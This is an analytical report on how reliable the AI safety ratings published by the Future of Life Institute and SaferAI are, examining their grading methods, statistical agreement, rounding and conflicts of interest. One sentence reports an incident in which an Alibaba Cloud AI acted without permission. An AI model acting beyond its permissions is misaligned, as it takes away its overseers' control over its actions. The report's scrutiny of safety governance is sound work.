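# How reliable are the published safety ratings of frontier AI developers?

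## What are the published safety ratings, and what would make one reliable?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Since about 2023, a few non-profit and academic groups have graded these companies on how well they manage the dangers of their systems, and have published the results as letters, percentages or ranked tables. The grades tend to be low, and the top mark in the July 2026 edition of the best-known scheme was a C+.

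Much of the grading depends on a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its AI systems, such as help with making a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a system. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A framework typically lists the capabilities that would worry the company, the thresholds at which it will add safeguards or pause, and the people who decide. When Alaga and colleagues wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had a framework. Another 13 had promised one that May at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted 12 companies with a framework and six, including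 the French developer Mistral, that had promised one but not published it.

These frameworks now carry some legal weight. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must supply one to the EU AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But companies still write the frameworks themselves, and Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions, such as whether to pause development. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

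So outsiders began to compare and score the documents. In an early attempt, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, scored the safety policies that companies had set out in response to the British government. Google DeepMind got 75%, though it had not yet published its policy on scaling up capabilities responsibly. One argument for publishing scores is that they can shame companies, which care what recruits and regulators think of them. Another is that public comparisons show what is feasible. Once one developer has published detailed thresholds or hired outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to argue that nobody could be expected to do so.

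### The two main raters

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card in which seven outside experts give companies letter grades in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. The institute (FLI) is an independent non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The index's first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth and latest, from July 2026, covers nine. Anthropic came first with 2.66 grade points, on a scale where F is 0, C is 2.0 and A+ is 4.3, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. FLI writes for specialists and the general public, asks regulators for feedback, and clearly hopes the companies are reading too. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that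 FLI's survey of the companies was already affecting their internal discussions.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, specialises in risk management and helps to draft standards. When it released its first ratings in October 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that he wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk (Chow, 2024). An early version scored companies out of 5, and in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* SaferAI placed every company far below the 4 that would count as strong. The current ratings are percentages and cover only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, marked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The ratings are meant for regulators, investors, businesses that build products on the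 models, campaigners, and the developers themselves, who get a suggested improvement for every criterion. SaferAI helped to write one of the frameworks it rated, that of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote.

Smaller efforts include AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched in December 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), has a similar name to one of the developer ratings but scores AI models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on it without having a safety framework.

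### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether a rating is reliable may mean any of three questions, and a rating can do well on one and badly on another.

Statisticians use *reliability* narrowly, to mean whether a repeat assessment would produce the same score, whether done by the same assessor a month later or by a different assessor with the same evidence. *Precision* is whether the score can distinguish two companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese developer Z.ai 0.88 grade points and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, and listed them fifth and sixth. To justify that order, the scores would have to be precise to a hundredth of a grade point. *Validity* is whether the rating measures what people take it to measure, which here is how safely a company acts.

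A safety rating can be highly repeatable and precise but still give almost no information about whether a developer would hold back a dangerous model. This would be true of a rating based on the number of pages in each developer's safety framework. Anyone who counted the same pages would get the same total, this year or next, and the count would separate a 41-page framework from a 40-page one. But a developer could raise its score just by widening the document's margins.

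Designers of safety ratings also have to make sure that their ratings measure safety. Artificial Analysis included harmless requests in its index because a model that refused everything would have come top if only refusals counted. SaferAI's criteria check whether a framework describes a process, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining danger thresholds while setting them too high to catch anything. Mistral's complaint about its F from FLI is also about validity. Its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, and the company told Axios that FLI's approach penalises developers who leave safety controls to the businesses that deploy the models. Whether or not this complaint is justified, a second panel giving the same F would not answer it.

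A score that changes from one grading to the next cannot follow a company's conduct closely, because part of the score is noise. Suppose that half of the variation in scores between companies comes from chance differences between graders. Then the correlation between score and conduct, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, cannot exceed about 0.7 (the square root of one half), however well the rater chose the criteria.

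### Putting numbers on agreement and error

Inter-rater agreement is how often assessors give the same score, or how close their scores are, when they score the same evidence separately. For example, if two assessors judge the same safety framework against ten criteria, marking each as met or unmet, and their marks match on eight, their agreement is 80%.

Ada and Ben agree on eight of the ten criteria, but they would agree on about five if they both tossed coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If Ada and Ben each marked five criteria as met, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If they each marked only one criterion as met, and chose different ones,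 they would still agree on eight of the ten. But two assessors who each answer "unmet" 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa would drop to about −0.1, slightly worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters for AI safety ratings because so many marks are at the bottom of the scale. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve companies 0% for internal audit, and no company more than 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk. Nearly any two assessors would agree on items like these, so the raw percentage of agreement would overstate the method's reliability. Plain kappa also treats all disagreements on SaferAI's seven-step scale as equally serious, whether the two marks are 25% and 50% or 0% and 100%. Researchers often use a weighted kappa for such scales, which gives partial credit for near misses.

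FLI awards grade points and SaferAI awards percentages, but their ratings can be compared by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the companies. It ranges from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are the same. If one rater ranks four companies A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, the usual version of the measure (Spearman's) is 0.8. However, four of the 24 possible orders would score 0.8 or more against the first rater's list, so a second rater who ranked the companies at random would do this well one time in six. With so few frontier developers to rank, a high rank correlation can be weaker evidence than it appears.

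The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the average score over many repetitions. Suppose four experts give a company 1, 2, 2 and 3 grade points. The average is 2.0, a C. The standard deviation of their marks (a measure of spread) is about 0.8, and dividing it by the square root of the number of experts gives a standard error of about 0.4. With only four experts, a range that would contain the long-run average 95% of the time extends a little over three standard errors each way, from 0.7 to 3.3, or from D- to B+.

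Experts can agree more closely on the gap between two companies than on either company's grade. For example, a strict expert might give two companies 1 and 2 while a lenient one gives them 2 and 3, a gap of one point in both cases. A standard error doesn't capture a bias that all the graders share. Axios described FLI's panel as made up of several prominent researchers and advocates who have significant concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may well be justified, but if FLI drew another seven people from the same circles, it would probably get similar grades either way.

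### How good is good enough?

Whether a rating is reliable enough depends on what someone uses it for. A news story may need little precision. FLI's July 2026 report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table of results and as a C+ in the text above it, but the headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is true either way. Seven months earlier, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that labs like Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned some of the worst grades possible, which would still be true if those three labs traded grades.

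A safety team inside one of the companies, by contrast, can work from SaferAI's notes on a single criterion. It needs the reasoning on that criterion to be right, but hardly needs to know whether the overall score should have been 20% or 24%.

A rating needs to be much more reliable when money depends on it. A levy with rebate charges companies that score badly and pays the money to those that score well. For example, if two hypothetical rivals, Northgate and Southmere, scored below and above the cutoff respectively, Northgate might pay $10 million and Southmere would receive it.

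Suppose the cut-off is 2.0 grade points and Southmere's score would average 2.2 over many gradings, with a standard error of 0.4. If the errors are normally distributed, Southmere will fall below the cut-off by chance in about three gradings out of ten. If the grade were only published in a newspaper, such an error might change a C to a C-. Here, Southmere would pay $10 million instead of receiving $10 million, a difference of $20 million with no change in its conduct.

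Validity also matters more when a payment depends on the score, because companies then have a reason to raise their scores in the cheapest way. If the levy were based on page count, Northgate could hire a copywriter instead of testing its models more carefully.

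## How does the Future of Life Institute arrive at its grades?

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are averages of grades given by outside experts. The institute's staff decide which companies to include and which facts to look up, and the experts grade the companies on what the staff find. This section examines the July 2026 edition, which the institute's home page still listed as the newest at the start of December.

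### Companies, indicators and evidence

To choose which companies to grade, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) started with the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. It wanted companies that had a model near the top, or had once had one there and had kept investing since, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Mistral, the only European company, was new. DeepSeek and Mistral finished in the bottom two places, eighth and ninth, but the index includes only companies that FLI thought important enough to grade, so a developer with weaker models and worse safety practices would not appear in it.

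FLI then chose 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment has six, which cover tests that a company has run on its flagship model rather than tests it has promised. Current Harms has nine, which combine scores on public safety benchmarks with the company's record on matters such as privacy and watermarking. Safety Frameworks has four, adapted from SaferAI's criteria. Existential Safety has four, which cover plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability also has four, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. Information Sharing has ten, which range from publishing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's message) to lobbying on AI laws.

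FLI carried over 35 of these from December 2025 and added two to Current Harms, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use of AI.

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used research papers, news reports, benchmark results, system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and tests) and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, which define each indicator, give the reason for including it, list any relevant laws and summarize the evidence on each company. The sheets also explain Chinese regulation, because Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises than American ones but face more binding rules. FLI lets reviewers decide how much credit a company deserves for following the law.

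Reviewers had a sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical risk describes tests of Claude Opus 4.7 by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, who found it good at pulling together published research but overconfident about whether the steps would work. OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists nine sources of evidence, including questions on 52 laboratory protocols, with scores from 12 PhD-level scientists for comparison. Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model was "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. xAI gave test results but no risk level. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are marked "Not Mentioned".

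The reviewers had detailed evidence on how Anthropic tested Opus 4.7, which was not its most dangerous model. Anthropic had already released a more capable model, Mythos, to a handful of trusted organisations in April, NDTV reported. According to the sheet, Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos on two biological design tasks.

A second sheet covers elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A model may refuse a dangerous question in a routine test but answer it when given more time to think or a better prompt. Anthropic reported giving its model extra thinking time and specialist tools, and testing versions that don't refuse harmful requests. xAI reported only tests with safeguards removed, and four companies reported nothing. The entries mostly list techniques with an example or two, so a reviewer can see which techniques a company used but has to guess how hard the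 testers tried.

More of the evidence for the new indicator on safety incidents comes from courts and newspapers. The Future of Life Institute says such incidents lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to create sexual images of minors. They credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling a case in which its AI had acted without permission.

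### Seven reviewers and two rounds of averaging

The Future of Life Institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they volunteered their time. Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger are academics who work on machine learning or AI safety. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, Yi Zeng is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Trager is the only reviewer to have joined since December. The reviewers are open about their opinions of the industry. In a comment the institute published with the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

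Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain and does not grade the indicators separately. FLI converts the letters to grade points and averages them across the reviewers who graded that domain. It then averages the six domain scores, weighting them equally, to get the overall score.

Suppose five reviewers grade a company on governance, and four of them give it a C while the fifth gives it a B. The domain score is 2.2. Had the fifth agreed with the others, it would have been 2.0, and the overall score would have been about 0.03 lower. That is a small change, but it is three times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the July results from the Future of Life Institute:

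| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
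| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A story from the news agency AFP, published by NDTV, mistakenly reverses two places in the ranking, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Earlier, the same story correctly places xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek.

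FLI always rounds down when it converts scores to letters, which makes the grades look worse than the numbers. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. xAI fails with 0.65 because a D- starts at 0.7. The same rule fits the earlier editions. In December 2025, FLI gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for 0.98, when a D required 1.0, and in July 2025 it failed Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, with 0.62. By this rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, and the C+ in FLI's text is an error.

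If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would get higher grades without any change in their behavior. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Mistral would have the only F, and eWeek's headline that no major lab topped a C+ would have been false.

FLI gives domain results only as letters, and it seems to round those down too. If you replace each of Anthropic's six domain letters with the lowest score that would earn it, the average is 2.55, below its published score of 2.66. All nine companies' published scores are above the averages calculated this way, by between 0.06 and 0.31. With ordinary rounding, some would probably have been below.

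This explains why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud in the table, even though it doesn't have a better letter in any domain and has a worse one in governance. Its advantage must lie in the decimal scores behind the letters. An F covers the widest range of scores, from 0 to just under 0.7, while most other letters cover 0.3 or 0.4. A reader therefore can't tell whether the six companies with an F in Existential Safety did equally badly.

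### What FLI leaves to the reviewers

FLI, with good reason, doesn't tell reviewers how much each indicator should count within a domain. If the weights were fixed, a company that never tested its model for help with biological weapons might make up for it by doing well on less important indicators in the same domain. An expert reviewer can refuse to allow that. But reviewers' weighting applies only within domains, because the six domains count equally however many indicators they contain.

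If a reviewer weights the indicators in each domain evenly, each of the four governance indicators counts for 1/24 of the total, two and a half times as much as an information-sharing indicator (1/60). The three whistleblowing indicators together count for 1/8, four and a half times as much as dangerous-capability evaluations (1/36), which are one of the six indicators in Risk Assessment. Probably few of the seven reviewers would say that whistleblowing policy matters that much more than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

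Adding indicators also changes the weights of the existing ones. The Current Harms domain went from seven indicators to nine in July, so under even weighting a benchmark in that domain fell from 1/42 of the total to 1/54, though nobody had argued that it mattered less.

Reviewers can correct for all this within a domain by giving most of the weight to the indicators they care about, but they can't move weight between domains. Because FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out which weights any reviewer used.

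The written comments show that reviewers treated some evidence differently. In governance, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported a whistleblower or retaliation incident at these companies. A reviewer who counts silence as a failure will grade lower than one who counts it as mildly positive, even if they agree on every fact. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral are actively seeking defence work. But reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They may have marked the others down without saying so. If they didn't, Anthropic lost credit for something that most of its competitors also do.

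Not every reviewer grades every domain, either. FLI sensibly assigns domains by expertise, but its description of the method doesn't include the number of reviewers per domain. Using different reviewers affects comparisons between domains more than comparisons between companies. If a harsh grader reviewed Existential Safety but not Information Sharing, all nine companies would get lower grades in Existential Safety, but their order within it wouldn't necessarily change. So FLI's finding that Existential Safety is the industry's weakest domain could partly reflect who graded it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap is wide. Anthropic, for example, got a D+ for Existential Safety and a B+ for Information Sharing.

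Academics who study AI may depend on these companies for access to models or for research funding, so they can grade more freely if no company knows who gave it a failing grade. FLI could keep each grader's grades confidential and still publish the number of graders in each domain and how far apart the grades were.

### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025, FLI organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. One of the ten indicators FLI uses to grade companies on information sharing is whether they have endorsed its statement.

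There are reasons to include a company's position on the call for a legal ban. The panel's main complaint in July was that the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous, so a company's public position on stopping is relevant. That position is also easy to check, unlike most claims about safety. Endorsing the call asks less of a company than promising to stop alone, because a legal ban would bind its rivals too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a slowdown or pause, but only if their rivals stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. A company with that position could endorse the call without offering to fall behind.

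The case against is stronger. A company could endorse the statement and carry on as before, or test its models very carefully and still think that a ban would be unenforceable or would favour developers that ignored it. Its answer reflects its politics more than its safety practices, and has little to do with information sharing, which the domain is supposed to measure. FLI's position makes this worse. Another of the ten indicators credits companies for answering FLI's survey, so a fifth of the indicators in this domain reward cooperation or agreement with FLI. FLI is open about wanting the index to create what it calls reputational pressure, but a company that dislikes its grade now has an easy way to dismiss it.

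The indicator has little weight, but it could still change some letter grades because FLI rounds down. Under even weighting, going from an F to an A+ on it would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score (4.3 divided by 60). If the companies currently get no credit for it, that would be enough to raise Anthropic from a C+ to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, or xAI from an F to a D-. If no company has endorsed the statement, the indicator lowers every score without changing the ranking. FLI could avoid the problem by reporting endorsements next to the grades and leaving them out of the average.

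### What the companies say

Some of the companies' disputes are about facts. FLI reports American allegations that leading Chinese developers have military ties, and that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny them. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he doesn't know how the military used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. FLI prints this reply in its introduction.

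Mistral objects to the method itself, telling AFP in a story carried by NDTV that the report's framework does not suit how it develops AI models. AFP connected this objection with Mistral's open models, which were also the basis of its complaint to Axios about leaving safety controls to deployers. Tegmark replied for FLI that he was very disappointed to see Mistral come last, and that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting a survey response. The missing response may explain why FLI had so little evidence on Mistral, but it doesn't settle whether the framework suits the company's approach.

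Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (retraining) it. That is very hard once anyone can download the model. Two others cover system prompts and watermarking, but whoever runs a downloaded model can write its system prompt and may be able to turn off any watermarking. If Mistral scored zero on these three indicators and reviewers raised each to an A+, its score under even weighting would rise from 0.33 to 0.56, still an F. Also giving it an A+ on all four safety benchmarks, on the theory that deployers should be the ones to make a model refuse harmful requests, would raise its score to about 0.88. That is a D-, level with Z.ai.

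So on very generous assumptions, the objection could explain a difference of one letter grade, but it can't explain most of the gap between Mistral and the leaders. All three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and they finished in the bottom five along with Mistral and xAI. But Mistral and the three Chinese companies are also the four that have not published a safety framework. A company that releases open models can still write one, and it can still test for dangerous capabilities before release. If anything, it has more reason to test, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

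Deployers probably can't take over the job either. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested models from several developers and found that open ones were generally easier to manipulate, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, though the article doesn't mention Mistral. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, said that a business that hosts an open model itself would want to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Mistral's customers are in that position, and many will be less able than Mistral to check.

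## How does SaferAI score a company's risk management?

SaferAI's researchers mark 65 separate criteria, each with a set weight, and calculate the overall score from those marks. This gives them much less freedom than the Future of Life Institute's graders, who give one letter for a whole domain. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues marked this way totaled over 100 pages.

The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers how a company lists the dangers it knows about, looks for ones it hasn't thought of, and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know it was near that limit. Risk treatment covers security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, and ways of keeping the model under control. Risk governance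 covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge or check them.

Risk analysis depends heavily on pairs of thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. For example, a company might commit to keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) below 1% once a model can solve hacking challenges as well as a professional. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it should stop until it can. No company in the study scored more than 10% on setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse.

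Each criterion gets a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary account. The steps are smaller at the two ends because SaferAI thinks telling silence from a passing mention takes more precision than telling two middling answers apart. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said 100% meant that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own scale also refers to implementation, but its researchers see only what the company has written.

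Stelling and colleagues give the quotations they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks (12 companies times 65 criteria), in more than 100,000 words altogether. A company that disagrees with its mark on internal audit, for example, can find the exact sentence that lowered it, which it cannot do with a letter grade from FLI.

### From a sentence to a score

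One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every type of risk it covers. The definition can be in words, such as a description of a scenario. SaferAI suggests that a company could express its tolerance as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons.

Meta got the highest mark, 75%, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must "strive to prevent" in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI got 50% because it sets no risk tolerance for loss of control, although it is more precise than Meta about misuse, referring to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind got 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe", and says it sets no risk acceptance criteria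 for misaligned models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's scores for five companies from July 2025, lists the weights used to turn such a mark into part of an overall score. Defining a tolerance in words counts for a third of its group of criteria, and the other two criteria in the group cover putting numbers on it. The group makes up 80% of the section on risk tolerance, and how the company chose its tolerance makes up the other 20%. The section is 35% of its dimension, which is 25% of the overall score. The criterion is therefore worth about 2.3% of the overall score, so Meta's 75% on it contributes about 1.7 of the company's 21 points.

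The later study seems to use the same weights, because they reproduce its results. Meta got 10% on one of the numerical criteria and apparently nothing on the other. Its average for the group is then 28%, and 80% of that is 22%, the score Stelling and colleagues report for Meta's risk tolerance.

Some of these small marks are hard to defend. Meta got 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI gave the same kind of figures, a hundred deaths and a billion dollars, but it must have received no credit for them, because its 13% for risk tolerance is what marks of 50, 0 and 0 produce.

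The criterion also seems to have changed. It covers "most" risks in the July 2025 sheet, where Meta and xAI both got 90%, but all risks in the study. This may explain much of xAI's fall to 50%, though xAI also rewrote its framework in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues say they keep the method fixed so that readers can track a company over time, but changing "most" to "all" makes that harder.

### The results

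Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the other ten companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
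| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

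Each overall score is the average of four dimension scores. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25%, and OpenAI's is 33.25%. Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score, since OpenAI has a higher average on the other three dimensions.

Stelling and colleagues give several companies different governance scores in their discussion of the results than in their table. The discussion gives Google DeepMind 12%, G42 42%, and OpenAI 39% instead of 35%, while Anthropic has 49% in both places. The figures in the table are probably right, because they match the published overall scores. But Anthropic's lead is narrow enough that if OpenAI's 39% were correct, both companies would have an overall score of 34.25%.

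### What a percentage measures

Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contains about a third of what SaferAI wants to see, with the items weighted by how important SaferAI thinks they are. It doesn't mean that Anthropic has a 34% chance of avoiding a disaster, or that it is twice as safe as a company that scores 17%.

SaferAI's 65 criteria come mostly from risk management in older industries. They follow a proposal by Campos and colleagues, who combined those industries' practices with newer ones from AI companies. One reason SaferAI looked beyond AI companies is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had written their frameworks without explicit reference to the existing literature on risk management, as *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* pointed out.

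A low percentage can mean that a company has neglected something, or that nobody knows how to do it yet. The benchmark holds AI companies to standards that other industries had decades to develop, which may seem unfair. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from records of past failures, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems that help with bioweapons. Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also argue that AI companies may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines did, because some of the possible harms are irreversible. That is a good reason to want high standards early, but it doesn't make every standard achievable now.

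The peer ceiling helps tell these apart. To calculate it, Stelling and colleagues take the best mark that any of the twelve companies got on each criterion and apply the usual weights. An imaginary company with these marks would repeat its tests on Anthropic's schedule and describe its security in as much detail as Amazon, which names its encryption standards. It would also have a safety advisory group like OpenAI's and run emergency drills like NVIDIA's. It would score 51%, nearly three times the median, just by copying commitments that other companies have already published.

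Governance has the highest ceiling, at 75%, but the median company scores only 20%. Companies could copy risk committees and audits from one another or from banks, but most haven't. Risk analysis has a ceiling of 28% and a median of 17%, so even the best frameworks offer little to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores may be low because companies haven't adopted existing practices, while better risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet.

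For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five regarded as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Perhaps the leaders could learn from the others, or a company with weaker models may promise more because it doesn't expect to have to keep the promise soon. The scores aren't enough to tell which is true, but if the second explanation is right, 51% overstates what a leading developer would commit to.

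The ceiling also seems to contain a mistake. Its 28% for risk analysis is the same as OpenAI's own score, but it should be higher because other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria. For example, G42 got 90% on defining how secure a model must be, while OpenAI got 10%. Stelling and colleagues give the risk analysis figure as 30% elsewhere in the text, which may still be too low. But even if the correct figure were 40%, the overall ceiling would rise only to 54%.

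The ceiling reflects only companies' current frameworks, so companies could promise more than it suggests. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk. OpenAI later dropped it, and now no company scores above 10% on looking for unknown risks. In an earlier edition of the ratings, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, the ceiling was 53% and the best score was 35%.

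### Promises and their wording

SaferAI marks only whether a commitment is present, so a company could score well by promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work, which they don't have.

SaferAI takes points off for vague wording. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, it "may notify" them. xAI also replaced a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards with a statement that it may give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It lost marks for both changes.

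The penalty isn't consistent, though. Google DeepMind used to say it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through further testing. It now says it "may" update them "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues cite this phrase as an example of the vagueness that limits Google DeepMind's score, and they lowered its mark for monitoring safeguards because of the change. But they still gave it 75% on that criterion, the highest mark of the twelve, and they quote the same phrase as the reason.

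### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but they don't describe any separate arrangement for marking it, such as having someone outside SaferAI do it.

G42 could have benefited even if the scoring was fair. People who know the criteria can help a company write a document that meets them. The framework may also be better as a result, since the criteria are meant to get companies to make the commitments they call for. But the score is then weaker evidence about G42, because it partly reflects SaferAI's knowledge of its own criteria.

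At least one of G42's marks also looks generous. G42 got only 10% for internal audit, because checking that a company follows its policy is different from checking whether its controls work. It got 90% for external audit, based on annual audits that also check whether it follows its policy, plus a commitment to seek expert advice. Anthropic got 75% for outside reviews with much the same limitation. The detailed checklist may justify these marks, but somebody without a connection to G42 should make this kind of judgement.

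The conflict affects the peer ceiling, which includes G42's best marks, but not the order of the other eleven companies. For example, G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee, and no other company got more than 25%. Removing G42 from that criterion would lower the ceiling by about one point, based on the weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), another sheet of SaferAI's July 2025 scores.

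### From all public documents to frameworks only

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, xAI got 0 out of 5, Meta and Mistral were also "very weak", OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Anthropic scored highest. SaferAI looked at how companies searched their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks. It counted anything a company had published, including research papers and system cards.

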